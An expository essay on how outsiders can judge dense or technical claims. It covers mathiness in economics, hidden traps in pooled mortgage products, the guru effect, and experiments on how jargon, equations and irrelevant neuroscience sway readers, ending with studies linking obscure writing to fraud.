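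A reader can check whether a word changes meaning partway through an argument by writing down one definition and substituting it everywhere the word appears. If the argument works only when the definition changes along the way, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Accusations of mathiness need checking too. Romer's list of cases included a paper by Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman, but the economist Brad DeLong defended them in Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality* and said their critics were guilty of it instead. The blog Information Transfer Economics (2015) said the true mathiness was Romer's own point about limits. That seems wrong, since Lucas and Moll had made a claim about what people could observe. But an outsider who heard only the accusations could not tell which to believe. Romer says in *Mathiness and Academic Identity* that an ordinary error is not mathiness.

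### An assumption inside a technical step

A bank has 100 mortgages. Each pays $1 million unless the borrower defaults, and each borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting. The bank sells an investor the right to the first $80 million that comes in. The investor loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default, and a standard calculation puts the chance of that at about 0.08%.

In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2011) give an example calculation that assumes defaults are independent, meaning that one borrower's default makes another's no more likely. They call this assumption "a big if", though banks tried to justify it by combining mortgages from different regions.

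Suppose instead that a housing slump comes in one year out of ten and raises everyone's chance of default to 55%, while in other years the chance is 5%. The average chance of default is still 10%. But the investor now loses money in practically every slump, so the chance of a loss is about 10%, more than a hundred times the original figure. Checking the original arithmetic would not reveal the problem, because it is correct for independent defaults.

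A technical claim may be false if its conclusion is much more reassuring than the facts behind it. When each borrower in a group has a 10% chance of default, that figure alone doesn't suggest near-certain safety, so the safety must come from another part of the calculation. Non-specialists can ask what would happen if all the borrowers defaulted at once.

Specialists can miss such errors too. The same article says that if the default rate were 15%, the investor would still receive the full $80 million roughly 99.9% of the time. If defaults are independent, the correct figure is about 93%. The mistake doesn't affect the article's main result.

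An author can also drop an assumption that readers expect to find. In *What Assumptions Matter for Growth Theory?*, the economist Vollrath thinks this is behind Romer's complaint. Suppose that doubling a factory's workers and machines doubles its output, using the same design. If every worker and machine earns exactly what it adds to output, their earnings use up all the revenue, and nothing is left for the inventor of the design. So a model in which workers and machines earn that much must drop either the assumption that output doubles or the assumption that the inventor is paid. Vollrath says that several of the papers Romer criticised dropped one or the other and glossed over it.

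Andolfatto says he and Glenn MacDonald built a model in which firms take market prices as given and innovators still earn a return. Waldmann (2015) writes in *Thoughts on Eulers Theorem Denialism* that Romer considers Andolfatto's claims mathematically impossible. An outsider can't settle the dispute but can see which assumption to ask about.

### More than anyone has time to check

Suppose one of a paper's 60 steps is false, and each step takes an hour to check. The author may have written the false step in a minute. A reader who checks the steps in random order will need about 30 hours on average to find it, and a reader with time for only six steps will miss it nine times out of ten. It is a warning sign in a long argument if the author never says which steps the conclusion depends on, making it hard to tell which ones matter most.

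Often a false claim gets through because nobody checks it. A proof in Lucas's 2009 paper requires a fraction to be less than 1, but a formula on the same page implies that it is greater than 1. Romer calls this an easy mistake to make, but he was worried that colleagues, reviewers and editors had all missed it, which suggested to him that none of them were paying attention to the mathematics.

Romer compares the situation to George Akerlof's 1970 account of the market for used cars. Suppose a working car is worth $1,000, but one car in five is a worthless "lemon" that looks just as good. Buyers will then pay at most $800. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons remain, and people stop buying. Romer fears that readers who have wasted too much time on mathiness will stop taking any paper with equations seriously, and that authors will then have no reason to do the hard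 work of connecting their equations to their words.

### Rigging a portfolio in public

Arora and colleagues use the same idea of lemons to show how hard checking can be. In their model, a bank rigs a set of financial products in full public view, and buyers with ordinary computers have no practical way to detect it. They start from the fact that some problems are much easier to set than to solve. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977. Finding the two numbers from the product takes longer, and with known methods for ordinary computers, the gap becomes enormous as the numbers grow.

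In the model, set out in full in Arora and colleagues' 2012 working paper, a bank has many classes of loan. A class might be loans to people in one state with similar credit scores. Loans in good classes have a 50% chance of default. Some classes are lemons, and every loan in them defaults. The bank knows which classes are lemons, but buyers know only roughly how many there might be. The bank divides the loans into pools, taking each loan in a pool from a different class, and sells one product based on each pool. A product pays a fixed sum unless well over half of the loans in its pool default.

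Here is an invented example of how the bank can profit. Suppose there are 1,000 classes of 100 loans each, 50 of the classes are lemons, and the bank makes 1,000 pools of 100 loans. A product fails if more than 65 loans in its pool default. A pool without lemons will have about 50 defaults, give or take about 5, and will almost never reach 66. If the bank distributes the loans at random, each pool gets about five loans from lemon classes, and only about 5 of the 1,000 products fail.

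But the bank could put 30 lemons into each of 100 pools and scatter the rest. Arora and colleagues call these rigged pools a "booby trap". They would average 65 defaults, and about 45 of their products would fail. Across all the pools, about 47 products would fail instead of 5, although the loans are the same. When a product fails, the bank keeps whatever the good loans in the pool have paid, so it gains from every failure that buyers didn't expect.

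With numbers this small, a computer would catch the bank by looking for classes that repeatedly appear together. The trap is harder to detect in large pools, because the random variation in defaults grows only with the square root of the pool's size. In a pool of 10,000 loans, about 300 lemons (3%) would have the same effect as 30 in a pool of 100 (30%). Similarly, a small bloc of voters can swing a large election if everyone else votes at random.

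A buyer with unlimited computing power could still find the trap without knowing which classes were lemons. She would check every set of classes of the right size to see whether it appeared too often in some group of pools. Such a set almost never arises by chance, so she would refuse to buy if she found one. A buyer with limited computing power would need a shortcut, because there are about 10^85 ways to choose 50 classes out of 1,000, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

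Computer scientists treat the search for a shortcut as a network problem. Each pool and each class is a dot, and a line joins a pool to every class it takes a loan from. The booby trap is a patch with unusually many lines. The "planted dense subgraph" problem is to tell a random network from one in which somebody has hidden such a patch. Arora and colleagues assume that no feasible method can do this when the patch is faint enough. A method is feasible if its running time grows as a fixed power of the network's size, and infeasible if the time grows exponentially.

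Their result depends on that assumption, which nobody had proved when they wrote. They chose almost the strongest version consistent with the algorithms known at the time, and they say that better algorithms would reduce the damage a hidden trap could do. Healthy Algorithms, a blog on computing and health, points out that the assumption is about randomly generated networks, with or without a trap, rather than the worst case. This answers the objection that computers often solve problems that are hard only in the worst case.

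The result also depends on the seller knowing more than the buyers and selling many products. If the bank made a single product from all the loans, it could not choose where to put the lemons. The model's other assumptions favor buyers, who can see the contents of every pool and know the true chance that a good loan will default.

With all-or-nothing products like the ones above, a hidden trap can cost buyers more than the lemons themselves are worth. Buyers lose less with the more common type, where extra defaults reduce the payment gradually. For example, if lemons would cost buyers $100 without pooling, honest pooling might reduce that loss to about $1, while pooling with a hidden trap might reduce it only to about $10.

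Arora and colleagues give no evidence that any bank has done this. They say such evidence would be hard to find, because in some versions of the model buyers can't prove that the bank cheated even after losing their money. An honest bank also seems to have no simple way to prove that a portfolio contains no trap, although Arora and colleagues describe tamper-proof designs for simple cases. An honest author is usually better placed, because she can point out the steps that matter and help readers check them.

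### The guru effect

Readers can also persuade themselves that an obscure text is important. In *The Guru Effect*, Sperber (2010) explains this by how people trust authors and interpret their writing.

Suppose a student is reading a philosopher her teachers admire, and she comes to a paragraph she can't follow. If she had never heard of him, she might decide the paragraph was muddled and put the book down. Because she trusts him, she assumes it means something important and spends an hour working out what. If she finds an interesting idea, she gives him the credit, even if the idea is really her own. If she finds nothing, she concludes he is too deep for her. She still trusts him in both cases, so the hour's work hasn't tested whether she should.

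The effort may make her value the book more. The cognitive scientist Jim Davies, whom Oxenham and Sutton also quote, suggests that people like obscure writing partly because they value things they had to work for.

Other readers then strengthen the effect. In a passage that Oxenham and Sutton reprint, Sperber says that people who join in interpreting a difficult thinker gain recognition as "in the know", while those who stay out may seem dull. A student who hears others praise a philosopher suspects that her own interpretation doesn't do him justice, and looks for a more impressive one. Her praise gives the next reader a reason to trust him. Sperber describes admirers competing to find the interpretation that best shows the thinker's genius, and thinks that a reputation can grow far beyond what the work deserves.

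Ten people who learned from one another to admire a book are much weaker evidence of its worth than ten who came to admire it independently. They would praise it just as much if it were empty, so their praise would have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely help distinguish a good book from an empty one. Some difficult books do reward the effort, and two admirers giving the same account of what a passage claims, when asked separately, is a better sign. Sperber's account is a theory, and separate experiments have tested whether jargon impresses readers.

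### The curse of knowledge

Writers are often obscure without meaning to be. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Oxenham and Sutton quote, blames the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of imagining what it is like not to know something you know. An expert leaves out a step because it seems too obvious to mention, or uses a technical term without realising that readers don't know it.

Pinker describes two ways expertise makes writing opaque. Experts group many facts into a "chunk" and think with the chunk, but a reader who has never learned it sees only an unfamiliar word. Experts also think of things in terms of how they use them. In one paper, researchers showed people statements followed by the word "true" or "false", and described this as "the subsequent presentation of an assessment word". The researchers thought of the word as a tool for assessing statements and forgot that readers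 would want to know what it was.

Pinker adds that some writers do suspect their readers are lost, but fear insulting the ones who aren't. They would rather confuse some people than look naive by explaining the obvious.

A reader who sees only the finished text may find it hard to tell whether the author has skipped steps that experts know or is bluffing. Suppose you read "it follows that the additive damages the kidneys" in a paper and can't see why it follows. The author may have left out three steps that every toxicologist knows, or there may be no steps to leave out. The text looks the same in both cases, and either way you have to trust the author or give up. Unless deceivers write less clearly than honest experts, you can't tell from the gap which kind of author you are reading.

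Honest experts can also miss their own mistakes because of the curse of knowledge, since a step that seems too obvious to write down may also seem too obvious to check. If you can reach the author, you can ask for the missing steps. An expert who left them out by habit can usually supply them, and may then notice that one is wrong.

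## How far dense language changes what readers believe

Psychologists have run dozens of experiments to see whether unnecessary technical language impresses readers. They typically write two versions of a text, add jargon, an equation or a mention of the brain to one of them, and ask people to rate what they read. Some researchers ask how satisfying an explanation is and others ask how good the research or argument is, but only a few ask whether readers believe the conclusion.

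You can judge an explanation or a study differently from the claim it supports. You might find an explanation of how a food additive damages the kidneys satisfying, yet doubt that the additive does any damage. You might also think a study was poor but believe its conclusion for other reasons.

### Jargon in circular explanations

Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, report nine experiments with 6,698 people in total. In the first three, each with more than 700 people, participants read explanations of unfamiliar phenomena, such as the light some candy gives off when crushed. The circular explanation was only that crushing candy can result in visible light. The minimal explanation included part of the mechanism. The complete explanation was that crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, leading to discharges of energy that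 end up as light.

Each explanation came in three versions. One had no jargon, one had jargon added to it, and one had jargon in place of some of the ordinary words, which kept the length about the same. In the circular explanation of the candy, the jargon was about colliding "charged leptons" and electromagnetic waves. Participants rated how satisfying they found each explanation on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average ratings were:

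| Explanation | No jargon | Jargon added | Jargon replacing ordinary words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.81 | 3.49 | 3.21 |
| Minimal | 3.91 | 3.89 | 3.60 |
| Complete | 4.40 | 4.32 | 4.01 |

Adding jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.68 points. It made no detectable difference to satisfaction with minimal or complete explanations, and replacing ordinary words in these with jargon made them less satisfying. A circular explanation with added jargon still scored almost a point below a complete one without jargon. Different people rated the circular and complete explanations, but all the raters came from the same recruitment website within about a month.

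When jargon replaced ordinary words in a circular explanation, participants found the explanation more satisfying but rated it about half a point less comprehensible. Jargon also made them more inclined to ask an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true. This reaction is sensible, and it suggests that people can find a text satisfying without thinking they can judge it.

### Why readers find it satisfying

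Cruz and Lombrozo think readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume the jargon fills it. In one of their example explanations, burning scented candles changes how bladder cells replicate, which leads to bladder cancer. A reader may wonder how a candle could do that. If the text adds that the candles change "base excision repair", the reader may take this unfamiliar term as the answer, even without being told what it means or how candles affect it.

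To test the idea, they asked 1,014 people to rate how satisfying an explanation was and how many gaps it had. Adding jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.80 points and made them seem to have fewer gaps. It had no detectable effect on satisfaction with complete explanations. A statistical analysis linked a little over half of the rise in satisfaction to the drop in perceived gaps.

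Jargon also made the author seem more expert, but it did so for complete explanations as well as circular ones, so this effect can't fully explain why satisfaction rose only for the circular ones.

Readers may also have learned something from the jargon. Base excision repair is a real process by which cells mend their DNA, and a reader who half remembered this would have a hint of a mechanism. So Cruz and Lombrozo repeated the experiment with 509 people, replacing the jargon with invented words. In an explanation of why food waste produces greenhouse gases, "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" became "dryholysis and egenacidosis". The invented words still made circular explanations more satisfying, by about 0.4 points.

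In the next experiment, 1,012 people read explanations written as social media posts, again with invented words. Each person saw one post with jargon and one without, and then rated a third. Jargon raised satisfaction by about 0.3 points. This experiment differed in several ways from the one that found a rise of 0.8, so it is hard to say why the effect was smaller. The smaller figure may be closer to ordinary reading, because people outside a laboratory rarely rate two explanations side by side.

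The evidence that jargon makes explanations more satisfying is stronger than the evidence that it makes readers notice fewer gaps in them. Participants rated gaps and satisfaction together, so some may have reported fewer gaps because they already liked the explanation. Later experiments in the same paper do support the claim about gaps, since jargon had less effect after people had tried to answer a question about the phenomenon or explain it themselves.

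Cruz and Lombrozo point out that the readers' satisfaction need not be irrational. A reader can treat an unfamiliar term as a placeholder for something that specialists understand, as Hardwig could with "quark". This works if specialists do understand the term. Nobody understands "egenacidosis", but the participants couldn't tell that from the text.

### A meaningless equation

Equations can also impress readers, at least those with little training in mathematics. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested this on 200 Americans who said they had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. He had moved from pure mathematics to social science, and suspected that people in his new field were too much in awe of mathematics.

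Participants read summaries of two real papers from good journals, one about food sharing among the Meriam people of the Torres Strait and the other about how a criminal record affects people looking for work. Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two, chosen at random, about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation he had adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither summary mentioned anything that the equation's symbols could stand for.

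On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the research 4.7 points higher on average when its summary included the equation. The difference depended on what they had studied:

- people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated it 1.3 points lower, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance;
- people with degrees in medicine rated it 3.0 points higher, but there were only 16 of them;
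- people with degrees in the humanities or social science rated it 6.6 points higher;
- people with degrees in other subjects, such as education, rated it 13.9 points higher.

The equation had at least as much effect on people who had read more than 100 research reports as on those who had read between 10 and 100.

Individuals varied widely around the average gain of 4.7 points, with a standard deviation of 21 points, so many participants must have given the summary with the equation the lower rating. The equation may also not have been the only reason for the gain. The extra sentence said that the researchers had developed a model, and a reader who couldn't assess the model might reasonably give them credit for the additional work. Eriksson didn't test a version that mentioned a model without showing an equation, so his experiment can't separate the two explanations. He also cautions that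 people with science degrees may differ from the others in more than their mathematical training.

Eriksson measured how good readers thought the research was, not whether they believed its findings. A reader could rate the study of job applicants a few points higher because of the equation without becoming more confident that a criminal record makes it harder to find work.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

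The best-known experiments of this kind add irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of behaviour. In 2008 the psychologist Deena Weisberg and her colleagues wrote good and bad explanations for 18 psychological findings. One finding was a form of the curse of knowledge, in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants read versions which added that brain scans had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe. This locates the effect in the brain but doesn't explain why people make the mistake.

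On a scale from −3 to 3, 81 people with no special training gave the good explanations an average rating of 0.86 and the bad ones −0.73. Adding irrelevant neuroscience barely changed the average for the good explanations, which was 0.90, but raised the average for the bad ones to 0.16. Twenty-two students in a cognitive neuroscience class also rated the bad explanations higher when they included the neuroscience. But 48 experts did not, and they found the good explanations less satisfying with the neuroscience than without it.

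Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, repeated the study online with 430 people, ranging from those without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. As in the original, the irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. But they found no clear sign that it raised ratings of bad explanations more than good ones.

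Väth and colleagues were most struck by how little the ratings of good and bad explanations differed. Good explanations averaged 0.89, and bad ones, which only repeated the findings in other words, averaged 0.20. Even some experts gave bad explanations 2 or 3 points. Which psychological finding was explained affected the ratings about as much as the quality of the explanation did, so an experiment with only one or two texts could easily give a misleading result.

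They also had data from a lecture course in Göttingen, where 887 students had each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge between 2008 and 2022. On a scale from −2 to 2, the good explanation scored 0.83 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it. The bad one scored close to zero in both versions. Results varied widely from year to year, and the overall pattern became clear only after about 400 students had taken part.

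In the first of four experiments with a total of 385 students, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found that irrelevant neuroscience improved ratings of both good and bad explanations, and that adding brain pictures had no further effect. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, found that people also prefer longer explanations, so some of the appeal of added jargon may come from the extra length. Length can't explain all of it, because Cruz and Lombrozo made circular explanations more satisfying by replacing ordinary words with jargon, without making the explanations longer.

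The effect may not extend to other sciences as easily as researchers first thought. A 2016 study reported that people prefer explanations that refer to a more basic science, such as a biological explanation that mentions chemistry, even when the reference is irrelevant. In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (2025), Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues could not reproduce this preference in three online experiments, although some of their materials were identical to the originals. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis to suit the result.

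FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists another failed replication by students. This one is weaker evidence because it also failed to find a clear preference for good explanations over bad ones, a particularly strong result in the original study.

### From satisfaction to belief

To combine experiments that use different rating scales, researchers convert each result into an effect size. They take the difference between the average ratings with and without technical language and divide it by the standard deviation of the ratings. For example, if jargon raises the average by 0.3 points and the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the effect size is 0.2. By convention, psychologists call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

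Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, which combined 60 experiments on irrelevant neuroscience and found an overall effect size of 0.25. The effect was 0.28 in studies where people judged how satisfying or good the material was, or how well they understood it, but only 0.09 in studies where they judged whether it was convincing or whether they agreed with it.

Suppose you pick at random one reader who saw the neuroscience and one who didn't. With an effect size of 0.28, the first reader will give the higher rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the neuroscience made no difference. With an effect size of 0.09, the figure is about 53%.

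Bennett and McLaughlin noticed the difference between satisfaction and conviction only after looking at the data, so it needs confirmation. The second figure is also questionable, because 11 of the 18 studies behind it belong to one line of research on brain pictures. McCabe and Castel started that research in 2008, when they reported that a picture of a brain made the accompanying information more credible. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people. Combined with the original data, these gave an effect of just 0.07 points on a 4-point scale.

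The meta-analysis also found that pictures have less effect than text, so the figure of 0.09 is better evidence about brain pictures than about dense writing. The seven studies from outside this line of research also found little effect on conviction, with effect sizes between −0.08 and 0.12, but seven studies is a small sample.

Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah (2014) added neuroscience to a description of research that contained a flaw. People who read the neuroscience rated their understanding of the material much higher than other readers did (effect size 0.94), and its quality slightly higher. But they found it no more convincing, and were no better or worse at spotting the flaw.

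Most of the experiments on jargon and neuroscience test whether people accept empty explanations of real phenomena, rather than false claims. For example, candy can give off light when crushed, and the curse of knowledge is a real finding. Someone who accepts a circular explanation of either has been too easily satisfied, but doesn't necessarily believe anything false.

Some experiments even present the claim as true. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues told participants that the findings came from solid, replicable research and asked them to judge only the explanations. Cruz and Lombrozo asked why scented candles cause bladder cancer, which assumes that they do.

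A more direct test would show readers a false conclusion with and without technical language and ask how likely it was to be true. Their existing opinions would probably affect the result. Scurich and Shniderman (2014) found that neuroscience made evidence more persuasive when the evidence supported what people already thought, but not when it contradicted their views.

### Explanations of a vaccine

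One experiment concerned a decision people were about to face. In *The seductive allure of technical language and its effect on covid-19 vaccine*, Silas, Jones and colleagues (2021) surveyed 996 unvaccinated UK adults in December 2020, about two weeks after the country approved its first covid-19 vaccine. Each person read one short explanation of how vaccination and herd immunity work.

The good explanations said that a vaccine contains a harmless form of the virus and trains the immune system to recognise it. The bad ones said that vaccines work because "you have the vaccine in your body". Some versions of each also contained unnecessary technical language. For example, a bad explanation might say that the vaccine enters the body "subcutaneously or intramuscularly".

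Technical language raised participants' ratings of bad explanations by 0.35 points on a 7-point scale and lowered their ratings of good ones by 0.24. But it had no direct effect on whether people said the explanation had made them more or less likely to get vaccinated. The quality of the explanation did affect their answers. Among people who read versions without technical language, those who read a good explanation scored 0.24 points higher on this question than those who read a bad one.

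Silas and colleagues then looked for an indirect effect. People who rated an explanation more highly also tended to say it had made them more willing to take a vaccine. If the higher rating caused the greater willingness, adding technical language to a bad explanation would raise willingness by about 0.08 points. This change is very small, and the causal assumption is doubtful. People who already favoured vaccination may have given higher ratings to any explanation of it, and participants answered the question about willingness before they rated the explanation.

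### Telling good explanations from bad

Readers often have to choose between a good explanation and a bad one, so the difference between their ratings of the two may matter more than either rating alone. In several of these experiments, technical language made that difference smaller:

| Experiment and rating scale | Difference without technical language | Difference with technical language |
|---|---|---|
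| Weisberg and colleagues, untrained readers (−3 to 3) | 1.59 | 0.74 |
| Cruz and Lombrozo, complete and circular explanations, jargon added (1 to 7) | 1.59 | 0.83 |
| Silas and colleagues, how good the explanation was (7 points) | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Väth and colleagues, classroom (−2 to 2) | 0.87 | 0.21 |

Technical language removed roughly half of the difference in the first two experiments and more than half in the others, except that Väth and colleagues found no reliable change in their online study. Where the difference shrinks, a reader's satisfaction is weaker evidence that an explanation is good (its likelihood ratio is closer to 1). Readers in these experiments still preferred the good explanations on average, even when both kinds were full of technical language.

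### Complex testimony in court

Dense language can also affect belief indirectly by changing what people rely on. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) tested this with 54 mock jurors, volunteers who watched a videotaped trial and gave a verdict. Two scientists testified about whether PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, could have caused the plaintiff's illness. The researchers varied how complex one scientist's testimony was and how impressive that scientist's credentials were.

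The jurors found the expert with stronger credentials more persuasive when the testimony was complex. With simpler testimony, they relied mainly on what the expert said, and credentials made little difference.

This is closer to a test of belief than most experiments on jargon, because the jurors had to decide what had happened. The complex testimony didn't persuade them by itself, but it made the argument harder to judge, so they judged the expert instead. Relying on the expert can be reasonable, since people with good credentials often know the subject. But it also means complexity can help a well-qualified expert with a weak case and hurt a less well-known expert with a strong one.

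The experiment divided jurors among four combinations of complexity and credentials, leaving only 13 or 14 in each. Comparing two groups of that size would detect a true difference of half a standard deviation only about a quarter of the time. When studies this small do find an effect, they tend to exaggerate it. People plausibly turn to credentials when they can't follow an argument, but this experiment gives little indication of how strongly.

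### The Dr Fox lecture

A famous 1973 demonstration seems to show that professionals can listen to a lecture of nonsense and think they have learned something. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to lecture to psychiatrists, psychologists and other educators as "Dr Myron L. Fox", an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. They coached him to fill the lecture with double talk, invented words and contradictions, and to deliver it with warmth and humour. The audience rated him favourably, and so did other groups who watched a recording.

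No comparison group heard the same nonsense from a dull speaker, so the lecture couldn't show whether the audience liked the language or the performance. Peer and Babad (2014) later showed the original recording to several groups of students. These students also enjoyed the lecture and rated it favourably, but when the researchers asked directly whether they had learned anything, they generally said no.

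### When jargon puts readers off

Technical language can also make people think less of a text or its author. Oppenheimer (2006) used a thesaurus to replace many of the words in graduate school applicants' essays with longer ones. Readers were less willing to admit applicants whose essays had the longer words. A thesaurus can produce clumsy or inaccurate substitutes, so in another experiment he simplified the summary of a sociology dissertation instead. Readers thought the author was more intelligent when they read the simpler version. A font that was hard to read also lowered readers' opinion of a text's author.

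Oppenheimer's explanation is that people dislike text that is hard to process and hold the difficulty against the writer. His readers were judging writers' intelligence and suitability for a course, not whether a claim was true. They also knew what most of the long words meant, so they could tell that the words added nothing. A reader new to a technical term such as "base excision repair" can't tell whether it adds anything.

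The communication researcher Hillary Shulman and her colleagues found similar effects with scientific jargon. In an experiment published in 2019, about 650 people read descriptions of technologies such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. Those given versions with jargon found the text harder to process, and this difficulty was associated with more resistance to the message, a greater sense of risk and less support for the technology. The jargon seems to have made people less inclined to believe what they read.

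SciComm Bites' *Scientific jargon* describes another experiment, in which jargon made messages about vaccination less credible. Adding infographics reduced this effect. Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon made the source of an explanation seem more expert. The two results are compatible, because a reader can think that an author knows a great deal and still distrust a message that is hard to follow.

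Differences in content probably explain much of the disagreement between these studies and the ones in which jargon impressed people. Oppenheimer's essays and the descriptions of new technology already had substance, and harder words only made them harder to follow. In Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, replacing ordinary words with jargon also made complete explanations less satisfying. It raised satisfaction only when the explanation was circular, and readers could imagine that the unfamiliar words supplied what was missing.

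## What obscurity alone says about a claim

Some readers in these experiments trusted a text or its author less because the text was hard to read. That reaction is sensible if false claims are written in obscure prose more often than true ones, and the larger the difference, the stronger the reaction should be. "Obscure" here means only that a text is hard to read, whereas an opaque text can be easy to read.

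### What technical language is good for

Specialists have good reasons to write in ways that outsiders find hard. Moldovan (2022), in *Technical Language as Evidence of Expertise*, compares telling people they have caught a cold with telling them they have symptoms of a viral disease of the upper respiratory tract. A patient gains little from the longer version, but another doctor learns from it that the cause is a virus, so antibiotics won't help. Technical terms also save time. A biochemist can write "tripeptide" instead of "three amino acids joined in a chain."

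Technical language is also some evidence of training, because learning to use a field's terms correctly takes time, usually among people who know the subject. But the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish interactional expertise, the ability to talk with specialists in their own language, from the ability to do the specialists' work. Moldovan points out that fluency shows at most interactional expertise. A non-specialist may not even be able to tell whether a writer is fluent, only that the words are unfamiliar.

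Because technical language suggests training, untrained people have a reason to copy it. Suppose 90% of trained writers on a subject use its vocabulary and only 10% of untrained writers do. The vocabulary then has a likelihood ratio of 9 as evidence of training. If imitation raises the share of untrained writers who use it to 60%, the ratio drops to 1.5.

Moldovan gives two conditions for this kind of misuse: the writer knows that the audience won't understand the terms, and uses them to persuade the audience that the writer is an expert. One example is a neck cream advertisement in a style and design magazine that offers a "bi-blinked dipeptide from Switzerland" and promises to increase "prolyl hydroxylase activity by 381%". Hardly any of the magazine's readers could say whether that would be good for their skin. In a biochemistry journal, similar words would not meet the first condition,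 because readers could ask how anyone had measured the 381%.

Moldovan also distinguishes technical writing from writing that is obscure even to specialists. The French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan borrowed the term "compactness" from topology, a branch of mathematics, and gave a definition that Alan Sokal and the physicist Jean Bricmont call gibberish. A correct definition would also baffle most readers, but a topologist could follow it.

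### Papers retracted for fraud

In *Linguistic Obfuscation in Fraudulent Science*, Markowitz and Hancock (2016) tested whether people with something to hide write less clearly. They compared 253 papers retracted for fraudulent data with 253 unretracted papers. They found the retracted papers in PubMed, a database of mainly biomedical research, and matched each with a paper from the same journal, usually from the same year and on a similar subject. They also looked at 62 papers retracted for other reasons, such as authorship disputes.

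They gave each paper a score on an "obfuscation index", which combines five measures on a common scale. A paper scores higher if it has:

- more jargon, meaning words missing from a computer dictionary of common English;
- more causal words, such as "depend" and "induce";
- more abstract language, which they measured by a shortage of articles, prepositions and words of quantity;
- fewer positive words, such as "support" and "inspired";
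- a lower score on a standard test of how easy it is to read.

The fraudulent papers averaged 1.17 on the index, against −0.46 for the unretracted papers and −0.86 for those retracted for other reasons, so retraction alone doesn't explain the difference. For jargon alone, Markowitz and Hancock report F(1, 504) = 11.37, which corresponds to a fairly small effect size of about 0.3.

The five measures together were poor at picking out individual frauds. A statistical model based on them classified 57.2% of papers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It flagged 153 of the 253 fraudulent papers (60.5%) but also 117 of the 253 unretracted ones (46%). A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a paper is fraudulent by only about 1.3.

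Fraud is also rare. Markowitz and Hancock cite an estimate that journals retract about 7 papers in 100,000 for fraud or suspected fraud. If those were the only frauds, the model would flag about 4 of the 7 and about 46,000 honest papers. Many frauds must go undetected, but even if 2% of all papers were fraudulent, a flagged paper would have only about a 2.6% chance of being fraudulent.

Markowitz and Hancock think that fraudulent scientists write obscurely on purpose, to make their papers harder to check. They point out that the fraudulent papers cited about 3.5 more references on average, and that papers with higher obfuscation scores tended to have more references. Extra references make checking slower, because the reader has to find and read another paper for each one. But a paper on a complicated subject may need both rare words and many references, so this is weak evidence of a motive.

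Also, 79 of the fraudulent papers had a first author working in Asia, compared with only 42 of the unretracted ones, so some of the difference in style might reflect how many authors were writing in a second language. Markowitz and Hancock found no sign that the gap in style between the two groups varied by continent, but that doesn't show how big the gap would have been if both groups had come from the same places.

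Comparing an author's fraudulent papers with his genuine ones avoids this problem. Markowitz and Hancock had earlier studied Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who invented data for many of his papers. His fraudulent papers scored 0.21 on the index and his genuine ones −0.21, but with only 49 papers the difference could easily have been chance. All these studies are also limited to frauds that somebody caught. Researchers whose fraud went undetected may have written more clearly or less clearly than those who were caught.

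### Annual reports with bad news

Companies offer a much larger sample. Li (2006), in *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, analysed 55,719 annual reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2004. He used the Fog index, which estimates how many years of education a reader needs to understand a text at first reading:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

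A text with 25 words per sentence and 20% long words scores 18, which conventionally counts as unreadable. The average annual report scored 19.4, while *Wall Street Journal* editorials averaged 15.2.

Reports from companies that had lost money scored higher than those from profitable companies, after allowing for factors such as size, age and industry. But the difference was only 0.16 points, equivalent to adding less than half a word to each sentence. The loss-making companies' reports were also about 20% longer, and Li calls both effects small.

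Li found a more substantial link between readability and future profits. When a profitable company's report was hard to read, its profits were less likely to last. About five cents less of each extra dollar of profit carried over into the next year at companies with fairly hard-to-read reports (the 75th percentile for difficulty) than at companies with fairly readable ones (the 25th). Li suggests that managers may have been hiding that their good results were temporary. If so, they don't seem to have fooled investors, because he found no link between readability and share performance over the next four years. He admits that what managers gain from complex reports "remains a puzzle".

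The accounting researcher Robert Bloomfield offered another explanation in a reply, *Discussion of "Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence"* (2008). As Goncalves, Gaio and Ramos (2022) summarise it, bad news may be harder to communicate. After a good year, a company can say that sales rose, but after a bad one it may need to explain a closed factory, a lawsuit and a change in how it values its inventory. Some of Li's results fit this explanation, since companies with volatile earnings or large unusual losses also wrote reports that were harder to read.

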